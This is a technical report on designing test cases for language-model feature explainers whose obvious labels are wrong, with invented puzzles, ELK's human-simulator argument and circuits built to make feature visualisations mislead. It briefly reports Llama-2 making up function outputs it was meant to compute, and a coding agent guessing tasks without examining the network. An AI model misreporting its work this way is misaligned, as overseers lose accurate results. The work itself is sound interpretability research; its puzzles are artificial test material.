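# Test cases for feature explainers in which the obvious human reading is wrong

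## Features, their labels and how a wrong label can look right

A feature explainer is a language model that writes short descriptions of the internal parts of another language model. Researchers use explainers because there are millions of these parts, too many for people to read. They usually collect the texts on which a part responds most strongly and ask the explainer what those texts have in common. The most obvious answer is often correct, but when it is wrong, the label still looks right to anyone who checks it against the same texts. Test cases built on parts whose obvious label is wrong help show whether an explainer has described the model or only given the label a person would guess.

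### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model computes a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its internal activity. A neuron is one entry in this list, and a direction is a weighted sum of the entries, so each has a single numerical value at every token. In this report, "feature" means either a neuron or a direction. A feature fires at tokens where its value is above zero and is silent elsewhere.

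Neurons are awkward to label, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the main tool for pulling them apart. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as two maps:

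z = σ(Uh + b)  and  ĥ = Dz + c

Here h is the list of numbers at one token. The map on the left turns h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero. The map on the right rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the few nonzero entries. Training reduces the squared error between h and ĥ while keeping z sparse. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of D is its direction. Shi and colleagues list SAEs with 16 million entries for GPT-4 and 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million ever fire. The people who train an SAE choose its size, so these figures are not counts of what the model contains. Training also does not guarantee that an entry has a meaning a person could state.

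A feature also affects what the model writes next. Its logit effect is how much it raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The research group EleutherAI estimates this effect by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the output of the model's last layer into token scores. In this report, a feature's actual function means both the rule that predicts its values on all text and its effect on the model's output.

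### The loop of explainer, simulator and score

Automatic labelling of language models took its usual form in May 2023 with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. This is history by now, since both models are long out of date, but most later work keeps the same design. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, notes for a class, give the particulars. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and kept, for each neuron, the 20 on which it reached its highest values. These are the neuron's top examples. GPT-4 acted as the explainer: it received the top examples, with the neuron's value at each token, and wrote a short label. GPT-4 also acted as the simulator, a model that reads only the label and some text and predicts the neuron's value at each token. The score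 was the correlation between the simulated values s and the true values a:

score = cov(s, a) / (σ_s · σ_a)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and a score near 0 means the label doesn't help predict it.

The team also used a stricter score. They replaced the neuron's values inside GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed. They divided this by how much the output changed when they replaced the neuron's values with their average, and subtracted the result from 1. This score reflects what the neuron does, but it took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. Neurons fire rarely and may not fire on any of a handful of random texts, so the team also reported scores on a mixture of top examples and random texts.

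OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI acknowledged in its summary that even a high-scoring label might do very badly on other kinds of text, because the label only describes a correlation. Leo Gao, a co-author, had noticed during the project that the labels tended to be too broad.

The models have changed since then, and the samples have changed to some degree. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that most methods still select strongly activating texts and pass them to an explainer, although the activation values do not always show which tokens caused the feature to fire. In many tests, the simulator now predicts only whether a feature fires anywhere in a passage. EleutherAI popularised this version, known as detection, partly because it costs less. At July 2024 prices, it cost about $125 per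 million features with a small model, compared with $4,700 for simulating every token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes explainers that receive up to ten top examples and five texts from each quarter of the feature's range of values. The test uses up to 50 passages on which the feature fires and 50 random ones on which it does not, plus a harder set of silent passages. *DECODE* (2026) explains that silent passages are needed because firing examples help a reader to see a pattern but cannot test whether a label is specific to it.

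### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best statement of what could go wrong here, though it addresses a different problem. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the security camera will show. The designers add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on people's answers, using only scenes so simple that people are sure what happened.

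This training could produce two different reporters. The direct translator converts the system's own picture of events into human terms, so it answers with what a person should believe. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answers on every training scene, so they have the same loss and the data cannot favour the direct translator. If the people make mistakes, the data favour the simulator, because it copies those mistakes. Their answers differ only when a thief has fooled the camera, which is the situation the designers wanted the reporter for.

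Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved a general version. If feedback depends only on a system's behaviour, training on it cannot guarantee an honest system, even if every piece of feedback is correct. The proof leaves open the empirical question of how often training actually ends in a simulator.

For features, the direct translator is an explainer that states the actual function. The human simulator states the obvious reading, which is the label a person would give after seeing only the top examples. Common practice does a fair amount to encourage the simulator. In the usual crowd study, raters look at top examples and judge whether a label fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object that such a study ignores whether the neuron fires on the other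 inputs that the label covers. These inputs are left out for a practical reason, since they estimate that checking one label against every input in an image collection, with three raters each, would cost about $600.

The problem remains when a model replaces the raters. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a simulator to score how well candidate labels match the contexts where each feature is active, then trains an explainer to produce the best-scoring label. If the obvious reading is wrong but scores highest, the explainer learns to give it, and the training loss does not reveal the error.

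An explainer is also limited by the evidence it receives, however it was trained. Suppose two features have indistinguishable top examples, but one tracks place names and the other tracks position in the document. An explainer that receives only top examples has no basis for labelling them differently, however capable it is, so it will get at least one wrong. It needs other evidence, such as the features' values on other texts, their logit effects, or their directions. Some newer explainers do work from the internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe the activity at a token and a second to rebuild the activity from the description. The descriptions sometimes make verifiably false claims about the text, though these usually fit its theme. Access to the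 internals therefore makes a direct translator possible but does not guarantee one.

A feature on which both kinds of explainer give the same label cannot tell them apart. If the obvious reading happens to be correct, then

P(label | direct translator) = P(label | human simulator)

and seeing the label leaves the odds between the two hypotheses exactly where they were. A thousand such features leave the odds there too. A high average score on ordinary features is therefore compatible with either explainer, and only features on which the two labels differ carry information about which one it is.

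Feature labels are easier to check than what happens in the vault. The people in the story cannot see behind the camera, but anyone who has the model can run a feature on any text and read off its value, including on texts where the two labels disagree. Part of the older problem remains. Christiano and colleagues considered having one person stage deceptive scenes and label them using inside knowledge, but noted that a reporter might then learn to simulate a more careful human. Similarly, whoever writes a test case for a feature label must be able to state the right answer, so an explainer that imitates a careful expert would pass. That seems tolerable for labelling, where the immediate worry is an explainer that judges like a hasty reader of twenty examples.

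### What makes a case counterintuitive

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treat a label as a set of strings, and read it as the claim that the neuron fires if and only if the input belongs to the set. The definition here builds on that. Let x be a token in its context. Write f(x) = 1 if the feature fires on x according to its actual function and 0 if not, and h(x) = 1 if the obvious reading predicts firing and 0 if not. Let T be the set of top examples and D a large body of ordinary text. The feature is a counterintuitive case if three conditions hold:

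- Fit: h(x) = f(x) = 1 for every x in T.
- Separation: h(x) ≠ f(x) for some x in D. Such an x is a separating input.
- Statability: a person can state f in a sentence or two, and the statement predicts the feature on T and on the separating inputs alike.

The obvious reading of a feature is tempting because it fits many of the feature's examples, but it fails on other inputs. A useful test case needs those other inputs to be common and clear-cut. "The Hague conventions" is a poor test of whether a feature responds to place names, because people can disagree about whether the phrase contains one.

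The statability requirement is meant to exclude features that have no rule to find, which can still look convincing. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and others of BERT, an early language model. Annotators read the sentences with the highest values and found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Patterns in top examples are evidently easy to find. If an explainer fails on a feature that nobody can describe, the failure is little evidence of whether it was simulating a human.

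Since the actual function includes the effect on the output, h and f can also differ in that effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might be helping to capitalize the next word or adding one to a count of sentences. Both versions fire on the same tokens, so a tester couldn't tell them apart from the neuron's value on any text and would have to look at what the neuron changes downstream.

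A test case should also come with hard negatives and matched controls. A hard negative is a text that resembles the top examples but does not make the feature fire. A matched control is a feature whose top examples look similar but whose obvious reading is correct. Without controls, an explainer could score well by rejecting every obvious reading.

### A worked example: the dateline feature

An invented example is a feature whose value is 10 on a place name in the first ten tokens of a document, 9 on any other token in that range, and 0 on everything later. (Features that track position do exist in real models, though they are rare.) Position alone determines whether this feature fires, and the extra point for place names affects only the ranking of its examples. News reports often open with a dateline, the name of the place the reporter is writing from, so the top examples are all datelines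 and the obvious but wrong reading is "place names".

In a sample of 1,000 tokens, the label and the feature compare as follows.

| Tokens | Number | Feature | Prediction from "place names" | Label correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early place names | 40 | fires | fires | yes |
| Early other words | 60 | fires | silent | no |
| Late place names | 60 | silent | fires | no |
| Late other words | 840 | silent | silent | yes |

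Precision, the share of the tokens covered by the label on which the feature fires, is 40 / (40 + 60) = 0.40. Recall, the share of the firing tokens that the label covers, is also 40 / (40 + 60) = 0.40. The label is poor, but its accuracy is misleadingly high at 88%, since it is correct on 880 of the 1,000 tokens, while a label that read "never fires" would be correct on 900.

Suppose the label is tested on 50 top examples and 50 random silent tokens. All 50 top examples are place names, so the label is correct on every one. Of the 900 silent tokens in the sample, 60 are late place names, so the label will be wrong on about 3 of the 50 random ones. That makes it correct on roughly 97 of the 100 tokens. If a simulator applied the label exactly, the correlation would be about 0.94 on those 100 tokens, but it is only 0.36 on all 1,000. OpenAI took 0.8 as the mark of a good explanation.

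| Test of the label "place names" | Share correct |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 tokens | 88% |
| 50 top examples and 50 random silent tokens | about 97% |
| 50 firing tokens from the whole range of values and 50 random silent tokens | about 67% |
| The 120 separating inputs | 0% |

The 97% comes from how the test tokens are sampled. The 60 early words that are not place names never appear in the test, because their values are too low for the top examples and too high for the silent tokens. Only the late place names could expose the wrong label, and random sampling picks few of them. Huang and colleagues make a similar argument about the scores of Bills and colleagues, which used five top texts and five random ones. Their example is a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". If a share p of all texts contains "2001", the chance that the five random texts expose the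 error is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p when p is small. For the dateline feature, with five random silent tokens and p = 60/900, that chance is 29%, so about seven tests in ten would give the wrong label a perfect score.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and *DECODE* both draw the firing tokens from the whole range of values, which is an improvement. Only about 20 of the 50 firing tokens would then be place names, and the label's score would drop to 67%. The score drops because the dateline label misses so many firing tokens. This sampling would not help catch a label whose only fault was covering too much.

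The figures for the dateline feature are made up, but real labels can also score well and be inaccurate. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 labels for 300 neurons on newly written sentences. All the labels had scored at least 0.8, but their mean precision was 0.64 and their mean recall 0.50. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight SAE features that never fired on passages newly written to trigger them, although their labels had scored above 0.9. For three of the eight, the passages may be at fault because they opened directly with the triggering words. Neither study identified the rule that its neurons or features follow, so neither shows that the labels were obvious readings of some other rule, but the results do show that a high score is far from ruling this out.

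### Wrong, too broad and too narrow

Most bad labels are wrong in a milder way, by being too broad or too narrow. Let H be the tokens that a label covers and F the tokens on which the feature fires. The label is too broad if H contains all of F and other tokens too, and too narrow if F contains all of H and other tokens too. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". For this feature, "the word stop" is too broad, with high recall and low precision, while "stop after don't" is too narrow, with high precision and low recall. The label "place names" is neither too broad nor too narrow for its feature, because H and F share 40 tokens and each has 60 that the other lacks.

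Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, think most real failures are labels that are too broad or too narrow, and they tested which scores can detect each fault. To simulate a label that is too broad, they took a correct label and added random inputs until it covered twice as many. Correlation fell noticeably for 99.9% of the neurons they tried when it was computed over all inputs, but for only 60% when it was computed over a sample of half top inputs and half random ones. They also count a label as too broad if it names a concept that the top examples merely happen to share. On that scheme, "place names" would be both too broad and too narrow, which is correct as a count of the inputs it wrongly includes and those it misses.

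A loose label and a wrong label need different repairs. "The word stop" is loose, and adding a qualifying phrase makes it correct. "Place names" is wrong. Narrowing it to "place names in the first ten tokens" raises precision to 1.00 but leaves recall at 0.40, and widening it to "all words" raises recall to 1.00 but lowers precision to 0.10. The correct label does not mention places, so an explainer can reach it only by giving up the idea that the top examples suggested. "The word stop" can satisfy fit, separation and statability, so those three criteria do not by themselves distinguish wrong labels from loose ones. A test author who wants wrong labels, and not just loose ones, has to check that separating inputs of both kinds are plentiful: tokens that the label covers but the feature ignores, and tokens on which the feature fires but the label does not apply.

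## Test cases written with a known answer

Because the dateline feature is invented, anyone can work out its value at every token and count its separating inputs without running a model. Researchers have built several test sets in the same way, fixing the rule first and then checking whether an explainer recovers it. Most of these researchers were not trying to mislead the explainer, so it helps to check how often the obvious reading is wrong in each set.

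### OpenAI's neuron puzzles

OpenAI wrote 19 "neuron puzzles" during its 2023 labelling project. Bills and colleagues credit William Saunders with the idea and Henk Tillman with the work. Each puzzle has a true explanation, some sentences with a value for each token, and a list of false explanations. The values were chosen to fit the true explanation, not recorded from a neuron. A tester can also use the false explanations to check whether a scoring method ranks the true explanation above them. Rajan Troll provided a human baseline, which helps to tell a hard puzzle from an unfair one.

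Three of the puzzles appear on the project page of *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), in which Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues compared five ways of showing the same texts to an explainer. OpenAI's format listed every token with its value. The alternatives put brackets around the strongly firing words, listed those words after the text, or combined the two, with or without the values. GPT-4 wrote three labels per puzzle in each format.

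| Actual function | A wrong label from GPT-4 | OpenAI's format | Brackets | Word list | Brackets and word list | Brackets, word list and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual word substituted into a common idiom | "idiomatic expressions and their variations" | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Historically wrong years | "numbers related to historic dates" | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
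| Words for stopping, only when negated | "verbs related to cessation or stopping" | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The wrong labels are the obvious readings. GPT-4 was evidently able to find the right ones, because it got none of the nine with the brackets and all nine when a word list replaced them. On these puzzles, at least, the explainer had enough evidence and failed because of how the evidence was laid out.

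The three printed puzzles may not be typical. Across all 19 puzzles, Lee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between numerical representations of each label and the true explanation. With GPT-4, the average was 0.856 for OpenAI's format, 0.860 for brackets and 0.866 for the word list, with standard errors of about 0.005. They describe the differences as on the edge of statistical significance because there are so few puzzles. The measure is probably also too coarse for this purpose. "Historical years" and "historically wrong years" are close in meaning, so a wrong label can score nearly as well as a right one. On the printed puzzles, none of the nine labels from the bracket format were right and three from OpenAI's format were, yet the bracket format had a slightly higher average across all 19.

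The obvious reading is too broad in all three puzzles, and a qualifying phrase would correct it in each case. For the dateline feature, by contrast, the explainer has to give up the topic altogether. The puzzle about stopping has the advantage of resembling a real neuron, the "don't stop" neuron that Leo Gao found during the same project.

### Functions with exceptions

Nineteen puzzles are too few to rank methods, and writing more by hand is slow. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023) describes 54 synthetic modules, each of which returns a high value for text related to a chosen phrase. The explainer recovered 88% of the phrases when it could draw on relevant text, 67% with that text restricted, and 68% with noise added to the modules. Such a module does what its top examples suggest, so it is closer to a matched control than to a counterintuitive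 case.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions generated by a program. Half of the main set is numeric, such as ax + b or |x|, and most of the rest acts on strings, for example by reversing a word. A smaller group is semantic. In some of these, the language model Vicuna-13B acts as a neuron and returns a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly a word relates to a concept such as "plants and botany". Others look up a fact, such as the capital of a country.

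The designers then complicated many of the functions, in ways that affect a simple description differently:

- **Composition** joins two functions. A neuron for "time and duration or plants and botany" makes "plants and botany" too narrow. Shifting the last letter of "apple" and then reversing the word gives "flppa", so "reverses the word" is wrong on every input.
- **Corruption** changes the function on part of its range. One function returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America, where it returns "undefined". "Country to capital" is then too broad.
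- **Noise** adds random variation to the output. The simple description stays correct but is harder to confirm.

FIND calls an explainer an interpreter. The interpreter could receive a fixed set of examples, choose its own inputs and run the function on them, or start from the examples and then experiment. The results below are for GPT-4, the strongest interpreter in 2023.

| Functions | Measure of success | Own experiments | Examples only | Examples, then experiments |
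|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Code with a small error | 33% | not reported | not reported |
| String | Code with exact matches | 23% | not reported | not reported |
| String | Description, multiple choice | 82% | not reported | not reported |
| Concepts | Description, multiple choice | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Facts | Description, multiple choice | 78% | 74% | 92% |

Schwettmann and colleagues report that the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Agents tended to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders or to *The New York Times*. They also missed small corruptions. Llama-2, a weaker model, often made up a function's output instead of running the function.

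These figures probably flatter the obvious reading. In the multiple-choice test, a second model reads the description and picks the matching input–output pair out of three, ten times per function. Only two of the ten come from the corrupted part, so "country to capital" can score 80% without mentioning South America. The numeric score is also forgiving. It counts code g as a success if

E[(f − g)²] / E[f²] < 0.1

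over inputs from −128 to 128. Suppose that f(x) = x, except that inputs between 40 and 50 return values close to 0. Code that returns x everywhere misses the exception entirely, yet its error is only about 0.015. FIND also prompts the agent to report the corrupted interval, and for present purposes that answer is more informative than the overall score.

Some of the same researchers applied the idea to images in 2024, using 85 synthetic vision neurons to test an agent that labels parts of image networks. To set the ground truth, they gave an object detector a written concept and used its confidence that the concept was in an image as the neuron's value. Some neurons respond to one concept, such as stripes, and some to either of two, such as trains or instruments. Others respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The dog neuron is a counterintuitive case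 of the loose kind, because all its top images show dogs but the label "dogs" is too broad. Human judges compared labels with the written concepts and preferred the agent's labels to those of an older method that saw only top images in 73% of trials, and to those of human experts in 53%.

The known answer is slightly less certain when a model implements the rule than when code does. The author knows what the detector or Vicuna was supposed to do, but the correct answer depends on what it actually does. Schwettmann and colleagues checked this for FIND and found that Vicuna gave an average of 0.85 to words that people associated with the concept and 0.08 to distractors. These averages are good, but Vicuna still misjudged some words.

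### What a maximum reveals about a function

Top examples show only where a feature's values are highest. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied how little the highest values can reveal about a unit in an image network. They examined feature visualisation, in which a program starts from random noise and adjusts an image until the unit responds as strongly as possible.

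They first built units whose visualisation is misleading by design. Take a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and a small classifier E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, and with ReLU(v) meaning v if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the circuit amounts to

B = ReLU(D − kE),  C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)),  A = ReLU(B + C)

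On a photograph, E = 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. While the program is building a visualisation, E = 0, so C is 0 and A equals D. The visualisation of A therefore shows a doughnut, although on photographs A responds only to feathers. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different method, which needed no classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly the same visualisation without changing that network's accuracy.

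The circuit does not carry over directly to text features, because their top examples are natural text, and the photographs that activate unit A most would still show feathers. Geirhos and colleagues thought a deliberate attack was unlikely and offered the circuit mainly as a proof of concept.

They then ran a sanity check on the unmodified Inception-V1, comparing the activity that a visualisation of a class causes in each layer with the activity that photographs of that class cause. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of one class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only after that. So the network processes a "cat" visualisation quite differently from a photograph of a cat, even though both excite the cat unit at the end. This is evidence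 against using visualisations to explain how the network handles photographs, but it doesn't show that they depict the wrong object.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a more general result. Suppose an observer knows a function's highest and lowest values, f_max and f_min, and the inputs that produce them. Guessing the midpoint everywhere guarantees an error of at most (f_max − f_min)/2. No other way of guessing has a better guarantee, because for every function there is another with the same extremes on which the guess is wrong by at least half the range for some input. This holds even if the observer knows that the function is a neural network, or that it only increases. The observer can't even be sure whether the function's value at a new input is closer to f_max or f_min. The exceptions are very simple functions, such as a straight line in one variable, and to some extent functions known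 to change slowly.

This worst-case result proves that a misleading f′ exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. An explainer also usually receives many examples, not just the highest one. Guessing from top examples relies on an assumption about which rules are common. That assumption may well hold for most features, and a written case tests what happens when it fails.

### Networks built from known rules

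A puzzle has no network behind it, so an explainer cannot run experiments on internal activity. Some researchers therefore build transformers, the type of network used for language models, around a known program. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes the usual steps. A researcher writes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr converts it into weights. These look unlike the weights of a trained network, so the researcher then trains a new transformer to carry out the same computation with more natural weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) mentions one collection of 121 programs and another of 86, which includes the retrained transformers.

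In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 of the retrained transformers. They traced 163 components back to variables in the original programs, which gave each component a known role. For example, in a network that computes the running fraction of "x" tokens, one component detects "x" and another averages the results. Each agent observed a component, proposed a role and tested it by changing the component's activity. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the overall task correctly in 83% of cases, compared with 75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 63% for GPT-5.4. Descriptions of single components were worse, with a best average of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

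Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. It changed the network's activity in only 15 of them, and in four it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. Yet its descriptions of the overall task were 77% accurate, the same as those of the more careful agent using the same underlying model. This suggests that the obvious guess about the overall task is right for many of these programs. The programs are good tests of whether an agent can analyze a network, but a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent reached it through that analysis.

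Compiled networks are also limited as tests of feature labels because their inputs are short sequences such as "c, x, a", which have no topic that could disguise a feature's true rule. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) describes a method that may get round this. It trains a pre-trained language model to reproduce a compiled program's internal values, so that a model that reads ordinary text contains a known rule. Nobody seems to have used this method yet to create misleading features.

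In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activity for testing SAEs from 16,384 known feature directions packed into 768 dimensions. Some features tend to fire together, and others can fire only when a "parent" feature is active. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this data to check whether common quality measures rise with an SAE's true quality. The features are random vectors with no text attached, so an explainer has nothing to label. None of the SAE designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried recovered the known features perfectly. Someone who plants a feature in a model and looks for it with an SAE would know the feature's rule, but would still have to check what the matching SAE entry does.

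### A full puzzle: the recipe list

The following invented puzzle uses OpenAI's format, but the obvious reading is wrong and not just loose.

*True explanation.* The feature fires on the first word of each item in a hyphenated list. Its value is the item's place in the list, capped at 10.

The feature can reach its maximum value only on lists of at least ten items. Suppose nearly all lists that long in the text collection are recipe ingredients, with one word per line. The top examples then show words such as "flour", "butter" and "cinnamon", and the obvious reading is "cooking ingredients". The feature also fires on shorter lists of errands or luggage, but too weakly for them to appear among the top examples.

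This test case has three false explanations. "Cooking ingredients" is the obvious reading. "Items in a list" is too broad because it includes numbered lists and lists within a sentence. "Ingredients at the start of a hyphenated list item" is too narrow, and is included to catch an explainer that identifies the layout but still limits the feature to ingredients.

The table gives six test inputs. A slash marks a new line, and the tested word is in bold.

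| Input | Feature's value | "Cooking ingredients" | "Items in a list" | "Ingredients at the start of a hyphenated list item" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| - flour / - butter / - **sugar** | 3 | fires | fires | fires |
| - passport / - charger / - **socks** | 3 | silent | fires | silent |
| - call the bank / - **renew** the lease | 2 | silent | fires | silent |
| Melt the **butter** over a low heat. | 0 | fires | silent | silent |
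| We bought flour, eggs and **sugar**. | 0 | fires | fires | silent |
| 1. passport / 2. charger / 3. **socks** | 0 | silent | fires | silent |
| **Correct predictions** | | **2 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **4 of 6** |

"Cooking ingredients" does worse than the label "never fires", which would be correct on three inputs. The other two false labels tie, but "items in a list" is wrong only on inputs where the feature doesn't fire, and the narrow label is wrong only where it does. The narrow label would therefore get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of hard negatives.

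A matched control would be a feature that fires on cooking ingredients anywhere, but most strongly in long recipe lists. Its top examples could be the same texts as the original feature's, so a fair version of the puzzle also includes some weaker examples or lets the explainer try its own inputs.

The six inputs test only whether the feature fires, but the true explanation also covers how strongly it fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) isolates strength with 80 synthetic features whose activation is high, medium or zero. Each feature comes with an exact explanation and one that swaps high and medium. Both predict firing on the same inputs, so a yes-or-no test cannot separate them. In the recipe puzzle, "strongest on the first item" would also be wrong about the values but pass all six tests.

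### Certainty, shortcuts and realism

The main advantage of a written case is that its answer is not in dispute. For a real component, the usual reference is a researcher's published explanation, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that apparent agreement with human explanations can be misleading. One reason is that an agent may remember the published answer. Khan and colleagues left out two networks for this reason, since many papers have studied the task those networks implement. An author can write new cases whenever the old ones become too familiar, which mainly takes the author's time.

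A test with a known answer can still be unsound. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a common test in which a model reads a label and a passage with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the label. In stored runs for GPT-2, passages where the feature was silent had 3.6 marks on average, and passages where it fired had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the silent passages, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on firing and on silent passages) of 0.969. The language models that read the labels reached 0.838. Chen recommends reporting every score next to that of the best rule that ignores the label.

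That advice needs adjusting for features that track position. If a feature fires on the first token of every passage, a rule based only on position is correct, and no label can score higher. An author could instead use the same passages for several puzzles with different rules, so that the way the passages were built does not reveal the answer to any one puzzle. Chen's other check, whether the score falls sharply when the labels are shuffled between features, would still be useful.

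The more serious weakness is that written cases may be unrealistic. The recipe puzzle requires nearly all long lists to be recipes. If recipes made up 95% of the lists with ten or more items, 20 top examples drawn at random from those lists would all be recipes only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Otherwise, the examples would include at least one other list, such as a packing list or a set of errands, which would give a careful explainer a clue. An author can leave such clues out, and the resulting case may be too hard because no real model and text collection would produce it. It may also be too easy in another respect, because real features fire weakly and inconsistently in ways that written values usually don't reflect.

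There is some evidence that rankings on artificial cases do not carry over to normally trained models. Gemini 3.1 Pro best described Khan and colleagues' artificial networks, but when they tried the agents on ten components of Llama-3-8B, a normally trained model, Gemini got one right and seven wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight right and none wrong. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single circuit and the task differs from labelling a feature. Still, it suggests using written cases to test whether an explainer can abandon an obvious reading at all, and features found in real models to measure how often it needs to.

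## Features that track position or layout

Features that respond to a token's position are probably the easiest real cases to search for. A short program can count the tokens between each token and the start of the document, the last line break or the last full stop. Researchers can then compare these counts with a feature's values on millions of tokens. The search doesn't use the feature's top examples, so a topic they happen to share can't bias it.

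### The rank-correlation screen

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, searched in this way among the dense features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A dense feature fires on more than 10% of tokens, far more often than a typical SAE feature. Some researchers suspected that dense features were by-products of SAE training. To test this, Sun and colleagues removed the dense features' directions from one layer's activity and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned very few dense features. When they removed the same number of other directions instead, an SAE trained on what was left still learned many. The density therefore seems to come from the model. They describe six kinds of dense feature, including ones that track position, parts of speech and the first letter of the next token.

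The screen for position has four steps:

1. Run the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each, or about 5.1 million tokens.
2. At each token, project the model's activity onto the feature's direction. The result is a number that varies even where the feature is silent. Sun and colleagues preferred it to the feature's own value because they expected the direction to carry position whether or not the feature fired.
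3. Count each token's distance from the start of the text, from the last newline and from the last full stop. These stand in for position in the context, the paragraph and the sentence.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between the projections and each distance, and keep the feature if ρ is above 0.4 or below −0.4.

Rank correlation replaces each number with its place in the order from lowest to highest. With n tokens and no ties, if d is the difference between a token's two ranks, then

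ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The table gives six tokens and two invented features, with ranks in brackets.

| Tokens since the full stop | Feature that is highest at the start | Hill-shaped feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 (6) | 1 (1) |
| 2 | 9 (5) | 7 (4) |
| 3 | 7 (3) | 9 (6) |
| 4 | 8 (4) | 8 (5) |
| 5 | 3 (2) | 3 (3) |
| 6 | 1 (1) | 2 (2) |
| **ρ** | **−0.94** | **0.03** |

For the feature that is highest at the start, the squared rank differences add up to 68, so ρ = 1 − 408/210 = −0.94. The ordinary correlation is weaker, at −0.79, because the values drop steeply and then level off instead of following a straight line. Using ranks fixes this, but it doesn't help with the hill-shaped feature, because its values rise before they fall, even though they depend just as much on position.

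Negative correlations with position also count because dense features tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. If one feature in a pair is most active at the start of a paragraph, the other is likely to be most active far from the start. The second feature might make the better test case, since a reader is less likely to notice that the examples all come from deep inside long paragraphs.

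Sun and colleagues found sentence and paragraph features mainly before layer 10 of the model's 26 layers, and features for position in the whole context at all depths. Their examples from layer 5 are feature 4341 for sentences, 8680 for paragraphs and 697 for the context. The sentence and paragraph groups overlap because newlines often follow full stops, so a feature that correlates with distance from one usually correlates with distance from the other. In their chart, Sun and colleagues counted features that qualified as both as sentence features. They also warn that an SAE may learn mixtures of the model's true dense features, in which case some of these features may have no single correct label.

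The cutoff of 0.4 is fairly permissive. Squaring it gives 0.16, so position may account for as little as 16% of the variation in a feature's ranks. Something else, possibly a topic, could account for much of the rest and determine which tokens reach the top examples.

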